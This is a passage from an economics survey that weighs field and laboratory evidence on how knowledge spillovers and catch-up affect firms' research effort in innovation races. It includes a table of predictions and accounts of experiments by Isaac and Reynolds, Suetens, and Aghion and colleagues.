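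Arora and colleagues do not measure how far apart the rivals are. A rival that cites a company's papers may be close behind or far ahead, so their result can't show how the response changes with the gap, or whether more spillovers led the firms to draw level more often.

The table sorts the evidence by what the models predict.

| Prediction when knowledge becomes easier to use | Evidence for | Evidence against |
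|---|---|---|
| Followers produce more inventions | Bell's patents outside telecommunications, German chemical patents in America, large firms' cancelled patents, earlier publication | Bell's patents in telecommunications, cancelled drug patents |
| Owners do less research (incentive effect) | Small firms that lose a patent, companies whose rivals use their science, trade-secret laws | German chemical firms, large firms that lose a patent, earlier publication |
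| Owners try harder once rivals draw close (escape-competition effect) | German chemical firms, especially in concentrated fields | Small firms that lose a patent |

The first prediction has the best support, and its two exceptions have plausible explanations. The second has mixed support, partly because the German case and the court rulings barely changed future protection. Only earlier publication and trade-secret law did, and the evidence from those two conflicts.

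None of the studies separates the incentive effect from the composition effect. The patent studies measure only the combined result. Png's study and the spending part of Hegde and colleagues' work come closer because they measure effort directly, but average spending also changes when the gap between firms widens or narrows, and neither study tracks that gap. The German study comes closest to tracking it, using the number of firms active in each field, but an active firm can still be far behind.

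### Races in the laboratory

In an experiment, the researcher sets the rewards and the rules of catching up, and can see how much each player invests at every gap between leader and laggard. The players are usually students competing for small sums, so the results are better evidence on whether the theory's logic is right than on the size of h.

Mark Isaac and Stanley Reynolds ran an early experiment of this kind in 1988. Players paid for a chance of making an invention, and the experimenters varied how much of the gain the inventor kept. Players invested less when the inventor kept less, as the memoryless patent race model predicts. This supports the idea that copying after a win reduces the incentive to invest, but it doesn't test the catch-up rate, which depends on how much laggards are helped during the race.

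In 2005, Sigrid Suetens published an experiment testing d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, in which each firm's research also cuts its rival's costs. Pairs of players chose how much research to do, with and without spillovers. When they could not make binding agreements, their choices settled close to what the model predicts for firms that plan separately. When they could, their choices moved towards the level that is best for both. The model predicts that firms planning separately do less research as spillovers grow, so the results support the idea that spillovers weaken the incentive to do research. However, neither player starts behind the other, so the experiment does not test how spillovers affect research when a laggard is catching up with a leader.

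A 2018 study by Philippe Aghion, Stefan Bechtold, Lea Cassar and Holger Herz matched the step-by-step race most closely. Each successful investment moved a player up one step, and the experimenters made competition tougher by reducing what two players earned when they were level.

The players behaved as the one-step race predicts. Under tougher competition, level players invested more, laggards invested less, and pairs spent less of their time level. The experiment recorded both the gap and the investment at each gap, so it could separate the incentive effect of competition from its composition effect. None of the field studies can do this for leaks. But the experiment varied competition, not the catch-up rate h, so the matching test for h would hold profits fixed and change how often a laggard draws level without investing.

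The laggards' response was strongest when the game was short. This also fits the theory, because in a short game a laggard has little time to benefit from a lead.
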